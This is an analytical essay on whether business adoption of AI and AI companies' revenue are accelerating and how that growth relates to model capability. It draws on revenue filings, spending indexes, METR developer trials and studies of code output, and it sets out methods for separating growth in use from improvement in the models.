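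Agents can work at any hour, so weekend activity is one way to look for unsupervised use. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, like their other card spending. The weekend share isn't rising either. This suggests that people still start and supervise most of the work. It doesn't show that agents are rare, since an engineer may start ten of them on Monday morning, and an agent that answers customers works only when customers contact it.

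Anthropic's latest Economic Index, published in June, reports that use of Claude has been moving from mostly conversation a year earlier towards long jobs that Claude carries out in Claude Code, a coding agent, or Cowork, a similar product for office work (Anthropic, 2026). How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median in Claude Code was a single human prompt.

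Token counts rise quickly when people switch to longer tasks. In Anthropic's data, a conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Someone who switches from asking for explanations to building apps can therefore use at least 15 times as many tokens in the same number of conversations. Token growth is thus a reasonable measure of depth of use, but a poor measure of how many people use AI.

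It is less clear whether people are handing over a growing share of their work. Anthropic calls a conversation automated when the user gives Claude a task with little further input, and augmented when the two work on it together. In September 2025, it classed about half of use on the Claude.ai website as automated, compared with 77% of business use through the developer interface. Anthropic reported that the website's automated share had fallen to 45% by November, and that use shifted slightly towards augmented again in February 2026. But The Decoder notes that coding was moving from the website to the developer interface, where Claude Code accounts for a growing share of use. If the people who delegate most left the website, its automated share would fall even if delegation increased overall.

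Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and found that the share of tasks they believed AI could do alone was consistently higher than the share Anthropic observed people in their occupations doing with Claude. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. These results give modest support to the view that capability is ahead of use, but they are opinions, and about 30% of the respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees.

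Part of the lag may be due to the organisational changes that deeper use requires. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces. Redesigning a department around agents may take months, much longer than buying subscriptions.

### What the revenue figures count

Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If a company takes in $4.2 billion in November, its annualized revenue is about $50 billion. For a company growing 10% a month, annualized revenue is 1.6 times actual revenue over the past twelve months. The starting period can be a quarter, a month or even one day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). According to *OpenAI’s Revenue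 Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of customers' usage over the year.

Sales through partners create another difference in reported revenue. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20. The AI company can count the sale gross, as $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, or net, as $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way, but its revenue is a quarter higher under the gross method. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts cloud sales gross in its filing to investors.

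OpenAI's revenue seemed to shrink in autumn 2026 because two reported figures counted partner sales differently. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion and explained that the earlier figure had been adjusted upward to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. According to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, OpenAI gave investors the lower figure too. Anyone who compared the $70 billion with an older net figure would have seen up to 40% growth from the difference in accounting alone.

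The method also affects which company looks bigger. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's $50 billion is about a quarter less, but its gross figure of nearly $70 billion is about the same. (Anthropic was probably earning more than its quarterly average by September, so it may have been ahead under either method.)

Anthropic's quarterly figures are better evidence of growth than leaked annualized ones, because they appear in a regulatory filing and are calculated with one method. The table combines figures from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) with Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filing. That reading implies the figure for late 2024, and Nolan's growth rates imply the one for early 2026.

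| Quarter | Revenue | Growth per quarter since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | $0.2 billion | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | About 90% (average) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.8 billion | About 85% (average) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Revenue growth accelerated in the second quarter of 2026, then fell well below its earlier pace in the third. The slowdown does not show in the year-over-year figure. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier, above the tenfold annual growth Amodei described in February. But if revenue kept growing at the third-quarter rate of 47% a quarter, it would increase less than fivefold in a year.

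Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic says lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, and without them growth would still have been only 52%. A shortage of computing power may have contributed, since Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term capacity.

OpenAI's growth stopped more abruptly. Its annualized revenue grew 50% between the second and third quarters, then stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, 20% below the company's target. OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing" and says its revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter, but both statements are consistent with flat revenue in October and November.

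Use can grow while revenue stays flat, because prices are falling quickly. In Ramp's data, businesses' spending on tokens rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October, while the average price per token fell 21%, so the number of tokens must have grown by more than a quarter in one month. Prices fell partly because customers chose cheaper models. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), Ramp reported that some businesses had made standard models the default for all staff because they cost less and still performed well.

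### Whether adoption is accelerating

Most of these measures are still growing, but few are clearly growing faster than before.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Latest pace |
|---|---|---|
| Eurostat | 5.4 points, or 67% (2023 to 2024) | 6.5 points, or 48% (2024 to 2025) |
| US Census Bureau | About 4 points, or 68% (year to September 2025, old question) | About 3 points in five months, or 45% a year (first half of 2026, new question) |
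| Ramp | About 2 points a month (January to October 2025) | 1 point a month (October 2025 to October 2026) |
| Anthropic's revenue | 144% (second quarter of 2026) | 47% (third quarter) |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | 50% (second to third quarter of 2026) | About zero (October and November) |

In the official surveys, adoption is accelerating in percentage points but slowing in percentage growth, so the answer depends on the scale, as it does for capability. Neither scale suits adoption shares, because they can't pass 100% and tend to follow an S-shaped curve. The AI Index figure can rise by at most 12 more points, so it is as uninformative about pace as a saturated benchmark.

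Businesses' plans also suggest that AI use is spreading steadily rather than suddenly. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, and TechInformed reports how these forecasts turned out. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21% were. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers the months up to early May, reports that between 20% and 23% of firms expected to use AI in the following six months.

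The evidence for acceleration is strongest for late 2025. Allen found that use of generative AI at work grew fastest in the latest quarter of data, which ended in November. In December, OpenAI reported in *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) that adoption among its own customers was "accelerating and deepening". Ramp's index, however, was flat in November.

Ramp changed its method in 2026 and revises past months as more transactions come in. It published 56% for July and 55.9% for September, yet reported growth in both August and September, so it must have lowered its July figure. A half-point change in one month is too small to show that adoption is surging or stalling.

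### Adoption dates and capability dates

If faster AI progress were driving adoption, use should surge after the breaks in the capability trend. Epoch AI dates one break to April 2024, and METR found another in October 2025, at Anthropic only. The next table compares these dates with the main changes in adoption.

| Period | Capability | Adoption and revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2023 | ECI record rises about 8 points a year | Ramp's index jumps after ChatGPT's launch, but EU business use rises only from 7.7% (2021) to 8.1% (2023) |
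| 2024 | ECI pace nearly doubles from April, and reasoning models appear in September | EU business use reaches 13.5%, and Ramp's index starts a ten-month rise around the middle of the year |
| Spring 2025 | ECI record stays on its new trend | Ramp's index stalls |
| October and November 2025 | Anthropic's pace roughly doubles | Ramp's index gains 0.9 points, then stays flat |
| Second quarter of 2026 | ECI record stays on trend | Anthropic's revenue grows 144% |
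| August to November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra sets a new ECI record, and Anthropic's unreleased models score far above its old trend | Ramp's index slows and then recovers, Anthropic's growth falls to 47%, and OpenAI's revenue is flat |

Adoption rose in both Europe and the United States in 2024, the year capability sped up, which fits the idea that better models bring in more users. But Eurostat publishes only one figure a year, so its data can't show whether the surge came before or after April. Mousicos (2025), in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off*, described the end of a ten-month rise in Ramp's data. That rise began before the first reasoning models came out. Adoption may have risen simply because many firms had finished testing the chatbots of 2023.

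Improvements in the models explain the stalls in adoption less well. Ramp argued in *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) that adoption had surged in 2025 because of a big improvement in the models, and that the effect had since faded. But the ECI record was still rising at about 14 points a year, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both came out in the month when Ramp's index was flat. Adoption surged and then stalled while the models improved steadily, so something else must also affect when businesses sign up.

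Wider use may lag behind improvements in models. Ramp's *Winter 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes a spike in adoption across all the sectors it tracks, and Anthropic's revenue surged about six months after the pace of improvement in its models changed. A six-month lag is plausible, given how long large companies take to approve new software. However, the leading companies release a major model every few months, so almost any surge will follow a release. To test for a lag, researchers would have to specify its length in advance and then predict the next surge.

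The Census survey cannot show whether US businesses in general responded to the late-2025 models, because the Bureau changed its question on 17 November 2025, a few weeks after the break METR found. Any change in pace at that point cannot be separated from the effect of the new wording.

Adoption and capability diverged most clearly at the end of 2026, when OpenAI's revenue stopped growing while its models held one of the top two places on the ECI and its pretraining loss was falling faster than ever. Forlini cites reports that the slowdown was partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Customers may have noticed the same weakness that showed up in Epoch AI's tests on its own work but not in the ECI.

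A company's revenue also depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that the share of Ramp's businesses paying Anthropic had quadrupled in a year, while the share paying OpenAI had grown by only 0.3%. Both companies' models improved a great deal over that year. If all the leading companies improved their models twice as fast, customers would have no new reason to switch, and each company's market share might not change.

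## Whether more AI use produces more output

Businesses pay for AI because they expect it to produce more or better work, but their spending doesn't measure whether it does. Most direct evidence comes from programming, where researchers can time tasks and count finished pieces of work.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known experiment found that AI slowed developers down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive just by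 writing longer code or splitting one job into several.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. At those averages, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, but the developers would believe it had taken 80.

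The setting was hard for AI. The developers already knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might save time on small or unfamiliar projects, and that later models might save time even on projects like these.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, probably in part because METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do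 without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take twenty.

This kind of selection can hide progress completely. Suppose AI saves 90% of the time on two of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 5% on the other eight. The true saving is 22%, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it measures 5%. If a better model then saves 90% on four of the ten tasks, the true saving rises to 39%, but the trial still measures 5% if the developer keeps all four out.

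Agents also made the tasks hard to time. An agent may work on a task for an hour while the developer mostly does something else, giving the task only ten minutes of attention. Recording the full hour makes AI look slow, but few people can accurately add up ten minutes spread over an hour.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration", meaning that developers work faster with AI than without it. That is different from models improving at an increasing rate, which would take at least three trials on comparable tasks to show. METR has run two, and their results are hard to compare. The 19% slowdown is an average for all 16 developers in the first trial, while the 18% time saving is for only the ten who returned, who chose new tasks. The intervals also overlap. METR is considering experiments with fixed tasks, which would be better for repeated measurement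 if new participants did them each time.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. OpenAI's staff implied a similar gain of about 1.7 times when they said what they would give up to keep their agents.

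The gain in speed from AI can differ from the gain in value because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quicker. Suppose a researcher spends seven hours of an eight-hour day on analysis that AI doesn't speed up, and one hour using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The day's work would have taken 17 hours without AI, so the researcher seems to be working twice as fast. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the dashboard and spent all eight hours on analysis. If the dashboard is worth as much as an hour and a half of analysis, the day's output is worth only 6% more. METR (2026) therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) use the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks like the dashboard, where the gain in speed far exceeds the gain in value.

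Even the value figures may be too high. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and METR's own staff, who knew this, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

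Survey respondents put the value gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. They expected the gain to keep growing, but more slowly than in the past year. This is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because it compares a memory with a forecast. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would replace both with estimates made at the time.

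### A company that doubled its code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records, which don't depend on what people remember, to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the project.) Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

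AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with the output of colleagues whose use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as use grew. The rest of the increase came in early 2026, for all developers at once. Better AI models or automated review could have caused it, but so could something unrelated to AI, so AI's total effect is somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times. The lower figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company set no limits on AI spending, so a typical firm would probably gain less.

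Developers don't seem to have split their work into more pieces to meet a public target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses poor code that stays in use for years and makes later work harder.

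Review became the bottleneck because the company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. Automated review made up the difference, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so the number of such pull requests rose only about 1.7-fold. If the company had kept that share at 39%, the same reviewing effort would have allowed total output to grow only about 1.7-fold instead of 3.1-fold.

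Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending per developer on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

### From written code to published software

A pull request is still an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through to published releases. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when fewer people used the tools.

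Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose by 180% with all the tools together, but releases rose by only 30%. The gap is slightly exaggerated, because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. Without them, commits rose by about 145%. Some of that rise may also be because developers adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. Developers who adopted Docker, which isn't an AI tool, made 23% more commits.

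Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the output of one stage is multiplied by G, the output of the next is multiplied by:

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

They chose the constants to fit the results for autocomplete, an early tool that only suggests code as the developer types. The last column of the table applies the formula to a tool that could write unlimited code instantly.

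| Stage | All tools, measured | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Unlimited code, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +1,630% | +228% | +228% | Unlimited |
| Files changed | +290% | +51% | +54% | +59% |
| Commits | +180% | +36% | +30% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +150% | +11% | +19% | +20% |
| Projects | +50% | +14% | +13% | +14% |
| Releases | +30% | +10% | +9% | +9% |

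In this model, going from 228% more code to unlimited code adds almost nothing to releases. A large improvement in AI's ability to write code could therefore leave the number of finished products almost unchanged. The calculation assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before, but they could use the time they save to review and test more code. Agents also help with later stages, and they raised commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from their effect on lines of code.

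The same difficulty affects estimates for AI companies. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic to calculate that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the code is as useful and concise, line for line, as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the result. At OpenAI, a shortage of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run, no matter how fast agents write the code.

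Coordination also takes time. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to use smaller teams, which have fewer communication problems, and to move people to the later stages of development. A company that followed this advice could publish more software even if the models it uses did not improve.

### Whether anyone uses the new software

More software doesn't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues found that Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Releases of Google Play apps and Chrome extensions also increased. But in all three stores, each month's new releases together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier releases had.

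The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time for more of them. If users install the same number of apps every month, doubling the supply halves the average number of installs per app, even if every app is better than before. Flat downloads therefore can't show that AI has stopped improving. The data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, and apps released in early 2026 have had little time to attract users.

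Demirer and colleagues also argue that the new apps aren't meeting needs that older apps missed, because a growing share of them attract almost no users. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. But that share can rise even while more new apps find an audience, which weakens the argument. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise by a third.

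### Better models or more practice

Output can rise because models improve or because people learn to use them better, and the two studies disagree about which matters more. Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits was fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Early users of autocomplete showed no such rise, and the model behind it didn't change. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models drove most of the increase.

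He and colleagues found that output grew as developers used AI more, but that AI users didn't gain significantly more than non-users after any of three model releases, including Opus 4.5. This is weak evidence against an effect of better models, because few developers still worked without AI, only 36 after the last release. The comparison would also miss any benefit that reached everyone in the same month, such as better automated review.

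The other study has the opposite problem because its comparison group comes from a year earlier. Anything else that changed in late 2025, including improvements to the Claude Code software, would look like an effect of the new model. Its data on early adopters also end only a few weeks after Opus 4.5 came out. A company could separate the two explanations by randomly choosing some developers to stay on the old model for a few months while their colleagues switch.

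## How to separate adoption growth from capability growth

Few companies will keep half their developers on an old model just to run that experiment, so outsiders usually have to use ordinary survey and sales data to separate growth in use from improvement in the technology. To do that, they need to know how much use can grow when the technology doesn't change.

### Accelerating use of an unchanged product

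The standard description of how a product spreads is the logistic curve, the S-shaped function that also appears in the ECI. If s is the share of people who use the product, t is time in years and k is a growth constant, then:

ds/dt = k × s × (1 − s)

Non-users hear about the product from users, so growth depends on the size of both groups. It is slow at first because few users can spread the word, and slow at the end because few non-users are left. Each year the ratio of users to non-users, s/(1 − s), is multiplied by e^k, which is about 2.72 when k = 1.

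| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people using it | 10% | 23% | 45% | 69% | 86% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 13 | 22 | 24 | 17 |
| Growth in number of users | | 132% | 94% | 53% | 24% |

The yearly gain nearly doubles and then drops, even though the product stays the same. Someone who saw only the first three years could easily attribute the acceleration to better models.

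The curve is a useful baseline for real data because k stays constant if nothing about the product or its market changes. In Eurostat's surveys, the share of EU businesses using AI rose by more percentage points in 2025 than in 2024, but k fell from 0.57 to 0.47. At a constant k, the share would have reached 21.7% in 2025 instead of 20.0%, so the larger gain isn't evidence of acceleration. Something did change earlier, because k was only about 0.03 a year between 2021 and 2023. The curve can't show whether the cause was better models, lower prices or the publicity around ChatGPT.

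Ramp's index is near the middle of the curve, where growth should be fastest. At 56% and k = 1, it would gain about two points a month. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports a gain of 0.4 points in August, which implies a k of about 0.2. One month is weak evidence, but a shortage of non-users can't explain growth this slow unless many of Ramp's customers will never buy AI.

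### Customers, tasks and prices

Revenue needs a finer breakdown, because it can grow in more ways than the number of users can:

revenue = customers × tasks per customer × price per task

If a company doubles its customers, each customer sends three times as many tasks, and the price per task halves, revenue triples (2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3), even if the model hasn't changed. Revenue can also fall when the model improves. Suppose a much better model brings in 20% more customers and 50% more tasks from each, but rivals with equally good models force the price down by 45%. Revenue then falls by 1% (1.2 × 1.5 × 0.55 = 0.99).

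The breakdown shows where the growth occurred but not what caused it. A better model can win customers, take on new kinds of task or justify a higher price, but a good sales team can produce the same growth. If tasks per customer have tripled, the next step is to check whether customers are sending more of the same tasks or tasks that the old model couldn't do.

Price per task is the hardest of the three to observe, because AI companies mostly charge businesses by the token. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. If the price of a token halves while a customer moves a job from a chatbot to an agent that uses ten times as many tokens, the price of that job rises fivefold. Average token prices also depend on which models customers choose. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that the price of economy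 models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years. When customers move from mid-tier models to economy ones, the average price drops even if no company changes its prices.

### Keeping the model fixed

To measure adoption on its own, we could count the use of one model version over time. Developers often sell dated versions, such as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, that are meant to stay the same. If use of such a version doubles, a better model can't be the reason, so the growth must come from something like a lower price, better software around the model, or new uses that customers have found.

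Separating adoption growth from capability growth requires a product whose underlying model stays the same, not just its name. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in early February 2026, nine months after its release. Anthropic put new models into it during that time, including Opus 4.5, so the figure mixes adoption with capability. The autocomplete tool that Demirer and colleagues studied comes closer to holding capability constant, because its model didn't change. Its early users' output didn't jump later, which suggests that practice alone doesn't produce sudden gains, but this result doesn't show how many new users the tool attracted.

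This method usually understates adoption, since customers leave an old version when a new one arrives. Use of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 could have fallen to nothing while total use of OpenAI's models multiplied. The method also doesn't measure how fast the newer models are improving.

### Keeping the task fixed

We can measure capability separately from adoption by fixing the task and tracking either the score or the price of reaching a given score. Neither depends directly on how many people use AI. The ECI and METR's time horizons are based on scores. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* measured how quickly the price of matching particular older models fell on six benchmarks. It fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year.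 The table shows some of the models used to calculate that figure.

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price of a 33% score fell about 300-fold in 21 months, with almost all of the drop coming by May 2024. After that the price barely changed, but the score available for 12 or 13 cents rose from 39% to 53%. Someone who tracked only the price of a 33% score would have concluded that progress had stopped.

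The measured rate of price decline depends heavily on what is held fixed. Du's halving time of 1.10 years means the price falls by a factor of only 1.9 a year, far less than any of Epoch AI's rates. The rates differ because this year's economy model is much better than last year's, so customers who always buy from the same tier get most of the progress as better answers rather than lower prices.

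Prices also depend on more than the technology. A company may cut its price because its chips have become cheaper, because a rival has undercut it, or because high demand keeps its servers busier. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* tries to remove the effect of competition by looking separately at models with open licences, whose prices fell significantly less than those of all models together. Adjusting for cheaper hardware as well leaves an efficiency improvement of roughly 3- to 10-fold a year.

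Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that Epoch's earlier price data leave out reasoning models and are probably unusually vulnerable to contamination. Reasoning models can write very long answers, so the cost of completing a task is a better measure than the price per token. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's very rough overall estimate is a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at the same range.

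The price of a given level of capability can fall while the best models improve at their usual pace, because companies can get better at making small, cheap models. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that the cost of matching GPT-4's score on WeirdML fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014. Halving every two months means a 64-fold fall each year. Yet WeirdML is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration in the record score.

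To tell whether prices are falling faster, we would need to compare rates of decline for the same task in two periods. In Epoch AI's early data, the steepest falls came in the final year, which ended in early 2025, but Epoch AI doubted that they would persist. In September 2026, it estimated the latest yearly fall at 13-fold. These estimates come from different methods, so the drop from 40-fold to 13-fold isn't evidence of a slowdown.

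Scores on a fixed task have a similar problem, because a company can raise them by paying for its model to generate more text. *The Price of Progress* links about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond to higher spending on generating answers. A stricter comparison would fix both the task and the budget.

### Keeping the users fixed

Total use can grow because new users arrive or because existing users do more. Tracking the same people before and after a model release excludes growth from new users. These people may also do more as they gain practice, but that happens gradually, so a sudden jump in their use at the release date suggests that the new model caused it.

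A comparison group makes this much more convincing. Suppose one group of developers switches to a new model and goes from finishing 100 tasks a month to 130, while a similar group keeps the old model and goes from 100 to 110. Whatever affected both groups, perhaps a deadline, accounts for 10 of the 30 extra tasks, and the new model accounts for the other 20. Demirer et al. and He et al. could only approximate this comparison with their data, and they disagreed about whether Opus 4.5 produced a jump.

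Even a clean comparison can mislead if people know that a release is coming. They may save their hardest tasks for the new model, which lowers output in the month before and raises it in the month after. A single release also shows only one improvement, so we would need to compare several, with the same people and similar tasks, to find out whether the improvement per year is growing. AI companies probably have the logs to make this comparison for their own customers.

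Comparing the dates of capability gains and surges in use takes much less data but gives weaker evidence. It can rule out a model as the cause of a surge that began before anyone could use that model, but it can rarely confirm a cause, because almost any surge follows some major release. Small companies also adopt new tools sooner than large ones, which can spread the effect of a single release over most of a year. Staggered access would help to identify the cause. For example, if a company released the same model in two countries three months apart, and use surged in each country just after its own release date, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation.

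### When a task becomes worth delegating

In the steady-engineering argument, use can also surge while capability improves at a constant rate. For example, if a job has ten steps and every step has to succeed, an AI that is 90% reliable per step completes 35% of such jobs (0.9¹⁰), while one that is 98% reliable completes 82%.

Whether a capability gain matters to a customer depends on how much time it takes to try the AI. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes by hand, and delegating it takes 30 minutes of writing instructions and checking the result. If the AI fails, the person still has to do the whole job. If the AI succeeds with probability P, the expected time is 30 + 60 × (1 − P) minutes, so delegating saves time on average only if P is above 50%.

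| Reliability per step | Jobs completed | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 78 minutes |
| 90% | 35% | 69 minutes |
| 94% | 54% | 58 minutes |
| 98% | 82% | 41 minutes |

These jobs break even at 93.3% reliability per step. A customer who cares only about time would delegate none of them just below that point and all of them just above it. In practice the change is less abrupt because jobs differ. With the same times, a five-step job would break even at 87% and a twenty-step job at 97%. An agent that notices its own mistakes can also recover from a failed step. Usage surges only if many jobs have similar break-even points.

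The threshold can also move while the model stays the same. If better software cuts the time for instructions and checking from 30 minutes to 15, delegation becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 25%, or 87% per step. A model that wasn't worth using for the job before could then become worth using.

Coding agents in early 2026 may be a real case. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in April that METR's time horizons had kept growing rapidly, and that the real world might have seen an even bigger shift as coding agents "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Both a threshold and the early years of an S-curve would produce this pattern. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the extra use comes mainly from new users, as on an S-curve, or from existing users handing over kinds of work they used to do themselves, as after a threshold. Demirer and colleagues found a jump among existing Claude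 Code users, which fits a threshold better, but the conflicting result from He and colleagues leaves this open.

If adoption surged because models crossed a capability threshold, the surge partly reflects capability growth, since it wouldn't have happened without better models. But it doesn't prove that capability growth accelerated, because steady improvement would have reached the threshold eventually.

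### How use feeds back into capability

Adoption is a result of capability, but it can also be a cause, because customers' payments help buy the compute for the next model. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure equaled more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. It calculated that AI companies' revenue would exceed that investment before 2030 if it kept tripling every year. If customers stopped buying, investors would probably stop funding the gap between revenue and spending, and capability would eventually grow more slowly.

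Extra revenue has a limited effect on capability, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. Suppose a company's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, which is about 3.6 doublings. If a surge in sales lets it double its training compute once, and its methods stay the same, it gets a little over three months ahead of schedule and then continues at the old pace. Higher revenue would accelerate progress permanently only if it raised the growth rate of compute. The supply of chips limits that growth rate, and when companies bid against each other for chips, some of the money only raises the price. Customers also compete with researchers for the chips a company already has, so a surge in use can delay the next model.

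AI companies' use of their own agents could affect capability faster, because no new data centre has to be built first. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If that is right, the work agents do for researchers there counts as adoption and also contributes to the next model's capability.

A fixed benchmark still measures how good a model is, however it was built. But because of the feedback, we can no longer treat adoption and capability as having separate causes, or assume that capability would have grown at the same rate if use had stayed low. To separate the effect of heavier use from that of better agents, an AI company could keep the model fixed for some of its research teams while they learn to use it more, and check whether their research speeds up.

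### Revenue in forecasts of capability

In August 2026, Epoch AI called the revenue of the leading AI companies "AI's most important number". That month, the AI Futures Project added revenue as an input to its forecasts of the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group had previously used METR's time horizons to forecast this milestone, but it was unclear which horizon an Automated Coder would have, if any.

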